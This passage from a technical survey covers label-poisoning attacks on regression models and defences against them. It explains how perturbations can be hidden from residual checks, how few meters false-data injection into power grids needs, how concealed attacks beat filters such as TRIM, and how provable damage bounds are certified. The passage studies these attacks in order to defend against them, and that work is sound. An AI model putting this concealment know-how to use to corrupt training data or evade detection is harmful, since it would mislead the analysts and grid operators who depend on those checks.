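An attack can escape notice even if it leaves some trace in the residuals. The table compares four ways of removing the lake's trend of −0.1 days per year.

| Attack | Years altered | Share of ‖δ‖² left in the residuals | Largest change in any residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 1 | 96% | 165 days |
| At most 10 days per year | 19 | 54% | 6 days |
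| Uniform | 100 | 24% | 3.3 days |
| 2-norm | 100 | 0% | 0 days |

The clean residuals have a standard deviation of about 14 days, so only the 1-norm attack would stand out. Random label errors would leave about 98% of their squared length in the residuals, because fitting a line with an intercept removes only two of the 101 dimensions.

### How many labels must the attacker control?

An attacker usually needs access to nearly every label to hide a perturbation perfectly. Suppose the features are in general position, meaning that any d records have linearly independent feature vectors. Then, for a non-zero v, xᵢᵀv can be zero for at most d − 1 records, so the attacker has to alter at least n − d + 1 labels. In the lake example, that is 100 of the 101 labels, and the 2-norm attack changes every label except the one for 1950.

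Controlling any n − d + 1 labels is also enough. The attacker needs xᵢᵀv = 0 for the other d − 1 records, and d − 1 such equations in d unknowns always have a non-zero solution. But the attacker can't freely choose the direction of v, because those d − 1 records may determine it.

Real features are often not in general position. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 houses has a yes-or-no feature for a neighbourhood that contains 12 of them. Raising those 12 prices by the same amount raises the neighbourhood's coefficient by that amount and changes no residual. If the neighbourhood has only one house, that house has leverage 1 and its residual is zero whatever its label, so the attacker needs to alter only one label.

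Mizera and Müller cover both cases with one quantity, N(X), the largest number of records that satisfy xᵢᵀv = 0 for the same non-zero v. N(X) is d − 1 when the records are in general position and at least 988 in the house example. A hidden perturbation needs at least n − N(X) false labels.

Altering about half that number of labels is enough to break any regression-equivariant method. The poisoned data then support two very different fits about equally well, as they do when an attacker controls half of all the labels.

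Mizera and Müller prove that some methods reach this limit when only labels are false. One method minimizes the Cauchy loss, log(1 + e²), which grows very slowly for large residuals. On the lake data, an attacker needs 50 false labels to move its fit arbitrarily far, compared with 26 for absolute loss. The Cauchy result holds only if the analyst finds the global minimum of the loss, which can have several local minima.

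An attacker who controls only some of the labels can only partly hide the changes from residual checks. Suppose they control a random share p of the labels in a large dataset and add xᵢᵀv to each of them. The coefficients shift by about pv. The residuals of the altered labels change by about (1 − p)xᵢᵀv, and those of the unaltered labels change by about −p·xᵢᵀv. With 30% of the labels, the attacker gets 30% of the shift that full control would produce, and 70% of the perturbation's squared length remains in the residuals. Once p exceeds one half, the residuals of the unaltered records change more than those of the altered ones.

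### One altered label

Altering a single label by Δ moves that record's residual by (1 − hᵢ)Δ, where hᵢ is the record's leverage, because the fitted value moves by the other hᵢΔ. The average leverage is d/n for d features and n records, so with many records and few features the residual moves by almost the whole change. With many features, it may move by much less. The house-price data of Jagielski and colleagues have 275 features and about 467 honest training records. If no feature is redundant, the average leverage under least squares is 0.59, and altering a typical label moves its residual by only 41% of the change.

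An analyst can recover the full change by predicting each label from a model fitted without that record. The false label does not affect this prediction, so the gap between the label and the prediction moves by exactly Δ. The analyst does not need to refit the model n times, because this gap, called the deleted residual, equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ.

Suppose 11 records have inputs 0 to 10 and each label is a tenth of its input. If an attacker lowers the label at input 10 from 1 to 0, that record's ordinary residual is −0.68 and its deleted residual is −1. The next largest deleted residual, at input 9, is 0.36, so the false label stands out.

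Deletion can fail to locate the false label when there are few records. In the three-point example with the last label raised by 1, the deleted residuals are 1, −1/2 and 1, so the first record looks as suspicious as the last. With three records and two coefficients, the residuals have only one degree of freedom, so they can show that something is wrong but can't identify which label is false.

Deleting one record at a time also fails when several false labels pull the fit in the same direction. Suppose ten records share the same features, each has a leverage of 0.09, and the attacker raises all ten labels by Δ. Each ordinary residual rises by only 0.1Δ. Each deleted residual rises by only 0.11Δ, because the other nine records still pull the fit towards the false value. The analyst would have to delete all ten together to see the full change.

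### The same algebra in power grids

Engineers who monitor electricity grids face the same problem. A control centre estimates the grid's state, mainly the voltage angles at its nodes, from meter readings of power flows. In the standard linear approximation, called the DC model, the readings equal a known matrix times the state, plus noise. The readings correspond to the labels, the matrix to X, and the state to the coefficients. The control centre fits the state by weighted least squares and raises an alarm if the length of the residual vector exceeds a threshold.

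In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove that an attacker who adds Xv to the readings shifts the estimated state by v without changing the residuals, so the false readings pass the check if the original ones would have. They also prove that controlling any n − d + 1 meters is enough for such an attack, where n is the number of meters and d the number of state variables.

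In practice the attacker needs far fewer. In a simulated grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, changing 10 meters was usually enough to give one state variable a chosen false value. If X had been in general position, the minimum would have been about 820. Few meters are enough because each reading depends on only a few nearby state variables, so most entries of X are zero, as with the neighbourhood feature. Finding the fewest meters for a chosen error is NP-hard in general, but a fast approximate method found these small sets.

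The choice of meters also matters less in the larger grid. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker a random 30% of the meters, a hidden perturbation existed in about 60% of trials on the 300-node grid and about 10% on the 118-node grid.

An attacker can also exploit the alarm's tolerance. If the residual vector before the attack is shorter than the threshold, the attacker can leave some of the perturbation in the residuals and still pass the check. When the meters the attacker controls allow a perfectly hidden perturbation, the error they can cause has no limit. Otherwise, the largest error is proportional to the unused tolerance, so a stricter threshold reduces the damage but causes more false alarms.

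These attacks falsify the live measurements a control centre uses to estimate the grid's present state, not the data used to train a model. The attacker must also know the grid's configuration, which changes often and which power companies guard. Someone poisoning a regression needs less information. The change to label i is xᵢᵀv, which depends only on v and that record's features, so several contributors could agree on v and falsify their own records without seeing anyone else's.

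### What a defender can check instead

Since hidden perturbations don't change the residuals, a defender needs information from outside the training set to detect them. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks on a power grid. In regression, the equivalent of these measurements is d trusted labels whose feature vectors are linearly independent. If xᵢᵀv is zero for all of them, v must be zero. With fewer than d independent records, some hidden perturbation leaves every trusted label unchanged.

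This guarantee is weak when labels are noisy. On the lake data, two trusted years rule out a perfectly hidden attack. But if the trusted years are 1900 and 2000, applying the 2-norm attack to the other 99 removes 94% of the trend and moves the residuals of the two trusted years by less than 5 days, well within their normal scatter. Fitting a separate line to the trusted records helps only if there are many of them. With 25 trusted winters spread evenly over the century, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.1 days per year, as large as the trend.

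Comparing labels with their original source is more powerful than checking residuals, because it removes the noise. If the feature vectors are in general position, a perfectly hidden attack leaves at most d − 1 labels unaltered, so any d labels include at least one false one. The defender should check records with extreme features, where the change is usually largest. On the lake data, the attack changes the label for 2000 by 5 days but the label for 1951 by only a tenth of a day, which rounding would hide.

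Residual checks and audits of this kind tend to catch different attacks. The 1-norm attack of Mei and Zhu falsifies one label, so a random audit would probably miss it, but that label is an obvious outlier. If an attacker spreads the change across more labels to avoid outliers, an audit is more likely to find one of them. If 10% of labels are false, checking 30 at random finds at least one 96% of the time. None of this helps if the labels were false when people first reported them, because then the auditor has no honest source to compare them with.

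### Attacks that trade damage for concealment

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues test what happens when an attacker deliberately avoids large residuals. Their attacker maximises

α × (error on validation data) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

after scaling the two terms to comparable sizes. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about concealment. The risk of detection is the product of two average squared distances, one from a line one residual standard deviation above the clean fit and one from a line the same distance below it. A simple penalty on distance from the clean fit would have drawn the false records onto the fitted line. The product lets them settle near the edge of the normal scatter, where they can still do harm.

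The attacker replaces genuine records with false ones and can alter both features and labels. The experiments cover seven poisoning rates from 0 to 45%, with results averaged over ten random splits of each dataset.

| Dataset | Training records | Features | Trusted records for DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 8 |
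| Appliance energy use | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

When the attacker put more weight on concealment, the linear models had lower error without a defence, but the defences also did worse. At α = 0.1, most defences gave a larger test error than no defence. Even at α = 1, where the false records are easiest to spot, some defences helped only when fewer than about 15% of records were false, and increased the error at higher rates. Huber regression performed poorly on every dataset except appliance energy use. TRIM, Proda and SEVER (a filter that scores records by their gradients) mostly did well at low poisoning rates and badly at high ones. DUTI, which has the advantage of trusted records, did well except on the Boston data, where it had only eight. Results for small neural networks on the loan and heart-disease data were similar.

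Part of this failure arises because the researchers set the filters to reject 40% of the records at every poisoning rate, since the attacker might control up to 45%. When only 10% of records are false, such a filter must discard at least a third of the genuine ones. A heavily concealed attack also does less damage, so filtering it out helps less, and the harm from removing good data may outweigh the benefit. The comparison shows that an aggressive filter can be worse than none, but not that a well-calibrated one would be.

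In a simulated example, TRIM kept some of the false records above about 24% poisoning, even though it was given the true number of false records. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think the false records had by then pulled the fit so far that their errors were no larger than those of the genuine records.

### How BayesClean uses predictive variance

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a filter, BayesClean, that doesn't need an estimate of the number of false records. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a predicted value and a variance for each record. The variance at input x is

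σ²(x) = s² + xᵀΣx

where s² is the estimated noise variance and Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. The second term shrinks as data accumulate. BayesClean estimates s² from the training data, so false records that disagree with the genuine ones increase it and widen the band of acceptable labels.

The filter accepts labels within 0.5 predictive standard deviations of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the researchers reject the flagged records too. This is severe. If errors are normally distributed, only 38% of clean labels lie within half a standard deviation of their predictions. (The published inequality compares the absolute size of the label with that of the band's upper edge. Taken literally, it would reject a label that exactly equals a prediction of −2 with a standard deviation of 1, so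 the description of a band around the prediction is presumably what the researchers intended.)

BayesClean was competitive with the other filters at low poisoning rates and better than most of them above roughly 20% to 30%, including against concealed attacks. Its benefit also varied less with the poisoning rate. In the simulated example, it removed the false records at 30% poisoning, where TRIM failed.

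### What carries over to labels alone

The study has no label-only attack, so its error figures can't show how much damage false labels would do by themselves.

A rough calculation suggests that altering labels alone does limited damage if the new labels stay within the normal scatter. If an attacker sets a random 30% of the labels in a large dataset to one residual standard deviation above the clean fit, every least-squares prediction rises by about 0.3 standard deviations, which adds about 9% to the mean squared error on new data. An attacker who can also alter features could give the same false labels more leverage.

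TRIM can fail for the same reason when an attacker changes only labels. The altered labels can pull the fit so far that honest records have larger residuals than false ones, as happens when an attacker lowers three of the 11 labels in the earlier example. The 24% threshold can't be applied to label-only attacks, because it comes from one simulation in which the attacker also controlled the features.

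No filter that relies on residuals would stop a perturbation of the form Xv. BayesClean, for example, would discard nearly the same records as it would without the attack, because its predictive variance depends on the features and the residuals, and the attack changes neither. This perturbation is outside the study's range, since in general position it alters almost every label and the study alters at most 45% of them.

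## Can a limit on the damage be proved?

A certificate is a proved upper bound on how far any attack within a stated budget can move a model or prediction. Testing a model against known attacks shows only that the worst possible damage is at least as large as the damage those attacks caused. In the warfarin test, for example, Flip barely moved Huber regression, but other false labels might have moved it much further. A certificate is exact if some attack within the budget reaches the bound.

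Most of the certificates below apply to one prediction at a time. The recovery guarantees for robust fitting are about the coefficients, and they rest on assumptions about the features that are hard for an analyst to check. A certified prediction is stable but may still be wrong, since even a model that ignored the labels and predicted the same value for everyone would be perfectly stable.

A certificate is useful even if an attacker has already altered the training labels. Suppose at most k of the current labels are false, each by at most Δ in either direction. Restoring the true labels is then a change within the budget the certificate covers, so a model trained on the true labels would give a prediction within the certified distance of the current one.

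### Exact ranges for linear models

With least squares, or ridge regression with a fixed penalty, the k largest label weights determine how far k false labels can move a prediction. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, use this rule to certify a range for the prediction, allowing a different limit on the change to each label. To find the top of the range, they multiply each label's weight by its largest permitted change in the direction that raises the prediction, then add the k largest results to the current prediction. They find the bottom in the same way, using changes that lower the prediction.

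In one example, the labels are 3 and 4 and the weights are −1 and 2, so the prediction is 5. If one label may be wrong by up to 1, the prediction can be anywhere from 3 to 7. This range is exact because permitted labels can produce both 3 and 7. The analyst can also increase the number of false labels one at a time to find the fewest that would move the prediction too far.

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, apply the same method to errors that may be unintentional. "Dataset multiplicity" is their term for the many versions of a training set that could plausibly have been collected. For example, if a company may have underpaid each woman by up to $10,000, the analyst lets each woman's salary rise by up to that amount and keeps the men's salaries fixed. The range also covers deliberate attacks, because it allows for the worst combination of errors.

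In their regression test, a model trained on 26,153 records from Wisconsin predicts people's incomes. The table shows the percentage of test predictions that can't change by more than $2,000.

| Largest change to one label | 1% of labels false | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 97.1 |
| $2,000 | 100 | 96.6 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 35.2 |
| $4,000 | 91.2 | 84.2 | 69.2 | 14.2 | 0 |
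| $10,000 | 69.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends only on the ratio of the label change to the tolerated movement in the prediction. The 69.6% figure therefore also applies to label changes of $50,000 if the analyst can tolerate predictions moving by $10,000. If label changes had no size limit, one false label could move a prediction any distance, so the method would certify nothing.

Changing k labels by at most Δ each perturbs the label vector by at most Δ√k in 2-norm, so the earlier limit on how far a prediction can move under a 2-norm budget applies. For a typical input from the same population as a large training set, that limit is about Δ√(pd), where p is the share of labels changed and d is the number of features. The limit therefore grows with the number of features, and more data doesn't reduce it if the attacker controls the same share.

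The classification tests by Meyer and colleagues mostly fit this pattern. On the income data, the share of stable predictions was about the same whether they trained on 20% or 80% of the records, and on synthetic data it fell as they added features. But on COMPAS, a smaller dataset about criminal defendants, with 0.5% of labels false, training on a fifth of the records cut the share from over 80% to 49.8%. This may be because the approximation is poor when there are few records relative to features.

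When a model classifies people by whether they earn more than $50,000, 50.7% of its predictions are stable with 1% of labels false. The figure is 61.3% for mortgage approvals, 72.8% for COMPAS and 84.4% for distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s. These figures aren't comparable with those in the regression table, because falsifying a class label always changes it by the full distance between the classes, and a small change is enough to move someone close to the cut-off across it.

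A larger ridge penalty makes predictions more stable but less accurate. Giving up two percentage points of accuracy raised the share of stable income classifications from 23.3% to 58.9% with 2% of labels false. On the handwritten digits, it rose from 60.8% to 94.1%. (Both papers print the ridge formula with the penalty subtracted, which is presumably a misprint, since subtracting it would make predictions less stable.)

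### Differences between demographic groups

Stability differs between demographic groups, though Meyer and colleagues report this only for classification. In four of the five US states they tested, men's income classifications were more stable than women's, sometimes by over 20 percentage points. In Oregon, where only 1.4% of the training records belong to Black people, White people's classifications were far more stable than Black people's.

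Under-representation doesn't explain every gap in stability between groups. The COMPAS data contain more Black defendants than White ones, yet with 2% of labels false, 40.3% of classifications of Black defendants were stable, compared with 56.6% for White defendants. When Meyer and colleagues balanced the two groups, stability rose for White defendants and didn't change for Black defendants.

The guarantee also depends on which labels the budget allows to change. An analyst who describes a pay gap as underpaid women will allow different labels to change than one who describes it as overpaid men, and will certify predictions for different people. In one test on income data with 12% of labels false, no classification was stable when the errors could be anywhere, but over 60% were stable when only White people's high-income labels could be wrong.

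The gaps could differ in regression. The range of a least-squares prediction depends only on the features and the budget, while the stability of a classification also depends on how close the person is to the cut-off. A group whose members have unusual features would have wide ranges in both cases, but a group clustered near the cut-off would be at a disadvantage only in classification.

### Certifying all predictions at once

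The exact method sorts the weights again for every new input. To save time, Meyer and colleagues also calculate a separate range for each coefficient, then combine these ranges to bound any prediction. For 10,000 income classifications in the 2023 tests, this took 31 seconds, while the exact method took 384.

The faster bound is valid but loose, because the label changes that move one coefficient furthest may not be the ones that move another furthest. In the three-point example, suppose every label can change by at most 1. The intercept and slope can then each move by 1, so the combined bound at input 1 is 2. But raising the intercept by 1 requires raising all three labels, while raising the slope by 1 requires lowering the first. Both can't happen at once, so the prediction can move by at most 4/3.

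### The median of many models

*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) certifies predictions without assuming anything about the data or the type of model. The analyst splits the training records into an odd number of separate blocks, trains a model on each and predicts the median of their outputs. A false record affects only the model trained on its block. The proof assumes the worst case, in which one false record lets the attacker set that model's output to any value.

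Suppose seven models value a house at 182, 190, 195, 200, 204, 209 and 260 thousand dollars. The median is 200, and each model the attacker controls can move it by one place in this list.

| Models the attacker controls | Lowest possible median | Highest possible median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 204 |
| 2 | 190 | 209 |
| 3 | 182 | 260 |
| 4 or more | No limit | No limit |

If any value from 185 to 215 is acceptable, the prediction can withstand the loss of two models. For an upper limit, the number of models that can be lost is the number at or below the limit minus the number that make a majority, which here is 6 − 4 = 2. The calculation for a lower limit is the same, except that it counts the models at or above the limit. Unlike the exact ranges for linear models, this certificate needs no limit on the size of a false label.

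The budget counts inserted and deleted records, so changing one label counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. If the assignment to blocks depends on the label, the altered record may move to another block and corrupt two models. A prediction that can tolerate two corrupted models is then guaranteed to withstand only one false label. An analyst worried only about labels can assign records to blocks by their features alone, so that each false label corrupts at most one model.

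### What the 50% and 30% guarantees cover

Hammoudeh and Lowd count a prediction as correct if it is within a set tolerance of the true value, so a certified prediction in their results is accurate as well as stable. The tolerance is 15% of the true value for house and diamond prices, 3°C for temperatures and three years for life expectancy.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's main result is a guarantee for up to 50% of test predictions when 1% of the training set is corrupt. They obtained it on data about house prices in Ames, Iowa, and about life expectancy, with about 2,600 training records each. Their method lets the models share some training data and takes account of models that one change can't overturn. To identify those models, they retrain each model without each of its records in turn. This shows that a model can withstand a deletion but not that it can withstand a false label, so the 50% guarantee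 doesn't appear to extend to label-only attacks.

The guarantee for 30% of predictions under 4% corruption does cover false labels. It comes from applying a nearest-neighbour method to the Ames data. The method predicts the median label of the training records most similar to the new one. False labels don't change which records are most similar, so each one replaces a single value in the median. But withstanding about 104 false labels requires at least 209 neighbours, or 8% of the training set. Using that many neighbours reduces accuracy, and the ensembles' best certified accuracy was up to 3.5 times as high.

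Splitting the data can itself lower accuracy, because each model learns from fewer records. Going from one block to the largest number tested reduced the ensembles' best certified accuracy by up to 28%.

For label-only attacks, an analyst could improve the certificate by calculating how many false labels each model can withstand. In the house example, suppose it takes at least 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 false labels to push the six models at or below 215 above that value. The attacker has to push three of them over, which takes at least 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 false labels. The prediction can therefore withstand four false labels on the upper side instead of two. If the models are ridge regressions and the size of each label change is limited, the analyst can calculate these numbers with the rule for linear models.

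### Label flips in neural networks

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on the damage for classifiers in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*. They calculate how many label flips would change each model's vote, then find the fewest flips that would change the whole ensemble's result.

A neural network can be certified by treating it as a kernel method. When a network is infinitely wide and trained with a penalised squared loss, its predictions equal those of kernel ridge regression with the neural tangent kernel. Its output is therefore linear in the labels, and the weights on the labels have the same form as in the earlier section on kernel ridge regression. With two classes, the analyst flips the most influential labels first and counts how many flips it takes to change the predicted class.

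All their experiments classify images, including those that use kernel regression. They report the number of flips that at least half of the correctly classified test images can withstand:

| Dataset | Few blocks | Many blocks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 219 flips with 10 blocks | 173 flips with 1,000 blocks |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 356 flips with 12 blocks | 82 flips with 1,200 blocks |

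The penalties in these tests were fairly strong. With very weak ones, more blocks improved the guarantee. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, a single kernel-regression model still had a certified accuracy close to 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. A disadvantage of splitting is that the attacker needs to corrupt only about half of the models. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that, for this reason, dividing a nearest-neighbour model into a large ensemble halves its certified budget.

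The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and for a real network it is an approximation that improves with width. A single kernel-regression model also needs a matrix with an entry for every pair of training records, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested such a model only on the 1s and 7s.

The method should also work for continuous labels, because the outputs are linear in the labels and the rule of the k largest weights applies. The flip counts wouldn't apply, because flipping a class changes a label by a fixed amount, while the change made by a false number can vary in size.

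### One optimisation problem for the whole training run

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the poisoned data, every gradient step of training and the final evaluation as a single optimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables mark which records the attacker changes. Setting the permitted change in features to zero restricts the attacker to changing labels.

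As it searches, the solver records the damage done by the strongest attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. If the two are equal, the certificate is exact. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

The regression test uses 320 records on the progression of diabetes. The attacker can alter only labels, changing 50 of them by up to 0.5 each to raise the average loss during training. The optimal attack makes the loss oscillate and prevents the linear model from settling, but this result does not show how large the errors on new patients would be. In a classification test with 100 training records, the solver proved an attack optimal within an hour only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels.

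All the experiments use linear models, and each certificate applies to one set of starting parameters and one order of the training data. A label-only certificate for a single prediction from a linear regression wouldn't need the solver. Each gradient step on the squared error is linear in the labels, so the prediction stays linear in them after any number of steps, and sorting the labels' weights in that prediction gives its exact range. The solver is useful for goals such as total loss, for features that can change, and for learners whose training steps aren't linear in the labels.

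### Adding random noise to the labels

Randomised smoothing can also provide a certificate. Rosenfeld and colleagues developed a version for linear classifiers, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues also use inside their ensembles. The analyst trains classifiers on randomly altered labels and takes a majority vote of their predictions. A few deliberate flips barely change the distribution of the random labels, so they can't overturn a large majority.

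With continuous labels, the analyst could add normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to every label, retrain many times and take the median prediction. If the attacker's perturbation has a 2-norm of at most s, it can't raise the median above the 84th percentile of the original noisy predictions. For a linear model, this limit equals the worst case that the weight formula already gives, so smoothing doesn't improve on it. Smoothing could help with learners that have no such formula, but they would need to be retrained many times. None of these studies tests smoothing on regression.

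### Assumptions, costs and budgets

| Method | Assumptions | Cost | Example of a certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range (Meyer and colleagues) | Least squares or ridge regression, with a limit on each label change | One sort per prediction and no loss of accuracy | 1% of labels changed by up to $10,000, for 69.6% of income predictions |
| Median of nearest neighbours (Hammoudeh and Lowd) | None about the data | Often a large loss of accuracy | 4% of records, for 30% of house-price predictions |
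| Wide networks (Mohgaonkar and colleagues) | Infinite width; tested only on classification | A large kernel matrix and some loss of accuracy | 219 of 50,000 labels, for half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images |
| Mixed-integer program (Sosnin and colleagues) | Fixed starting point and data order | Up to an hour for a few hundred records | 50 of 320 labels changed by up to 0.5, for training loss |

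The methods can't be ranked by the budgets in the last column, because each study certifies something different. The exact range best suits an analyst who already uses ridge regression, since it leaves the model unchanged. An analyst who can't limit the size of a false label needs a method that uses a median.

### What a label-only bound leaves unprotected

A bound for label-only attacks can be tighter than a general one because the analyst can trust the features. In linear regression, the features determine the weight of every label. They also determine which records are neighbours and, if the analyst uses them to assign records to blocks, which model each record can affect. The separate models in an ensemble can share a description of the inputs learned from the whole dataset, because learning it uses no labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' models do this.

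The bound fails if the attacker can alter features too. For example, a training set has 11 records with inputs 0 to 10 and labels equal to a tenth of the input. The attacker controls one record, and labels must stay between 0 and 1. If the attacker can change only the label, the least-squares prediction at input 10 always stays between 0.68 and 1.05. But if the attacker moves the record at input 10 to input 30 and sets its label to 0, the prediction at input 10 falls to 0.40.

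The bound also depends on a budget that the analyst must choose. The right budget can't be worked out from the training data, because adding a perturbation of the form Xv to the labels doesn't change the residuals. The analyst must judge who could have changed the labels, how many they could have changed and how large a change would have gone unnoticed. If the budget allows every label to move by Δ, no certificate for least squares with an intercept can be smaller than Δ, because raising every label by Δ raises every prediction by Δ.
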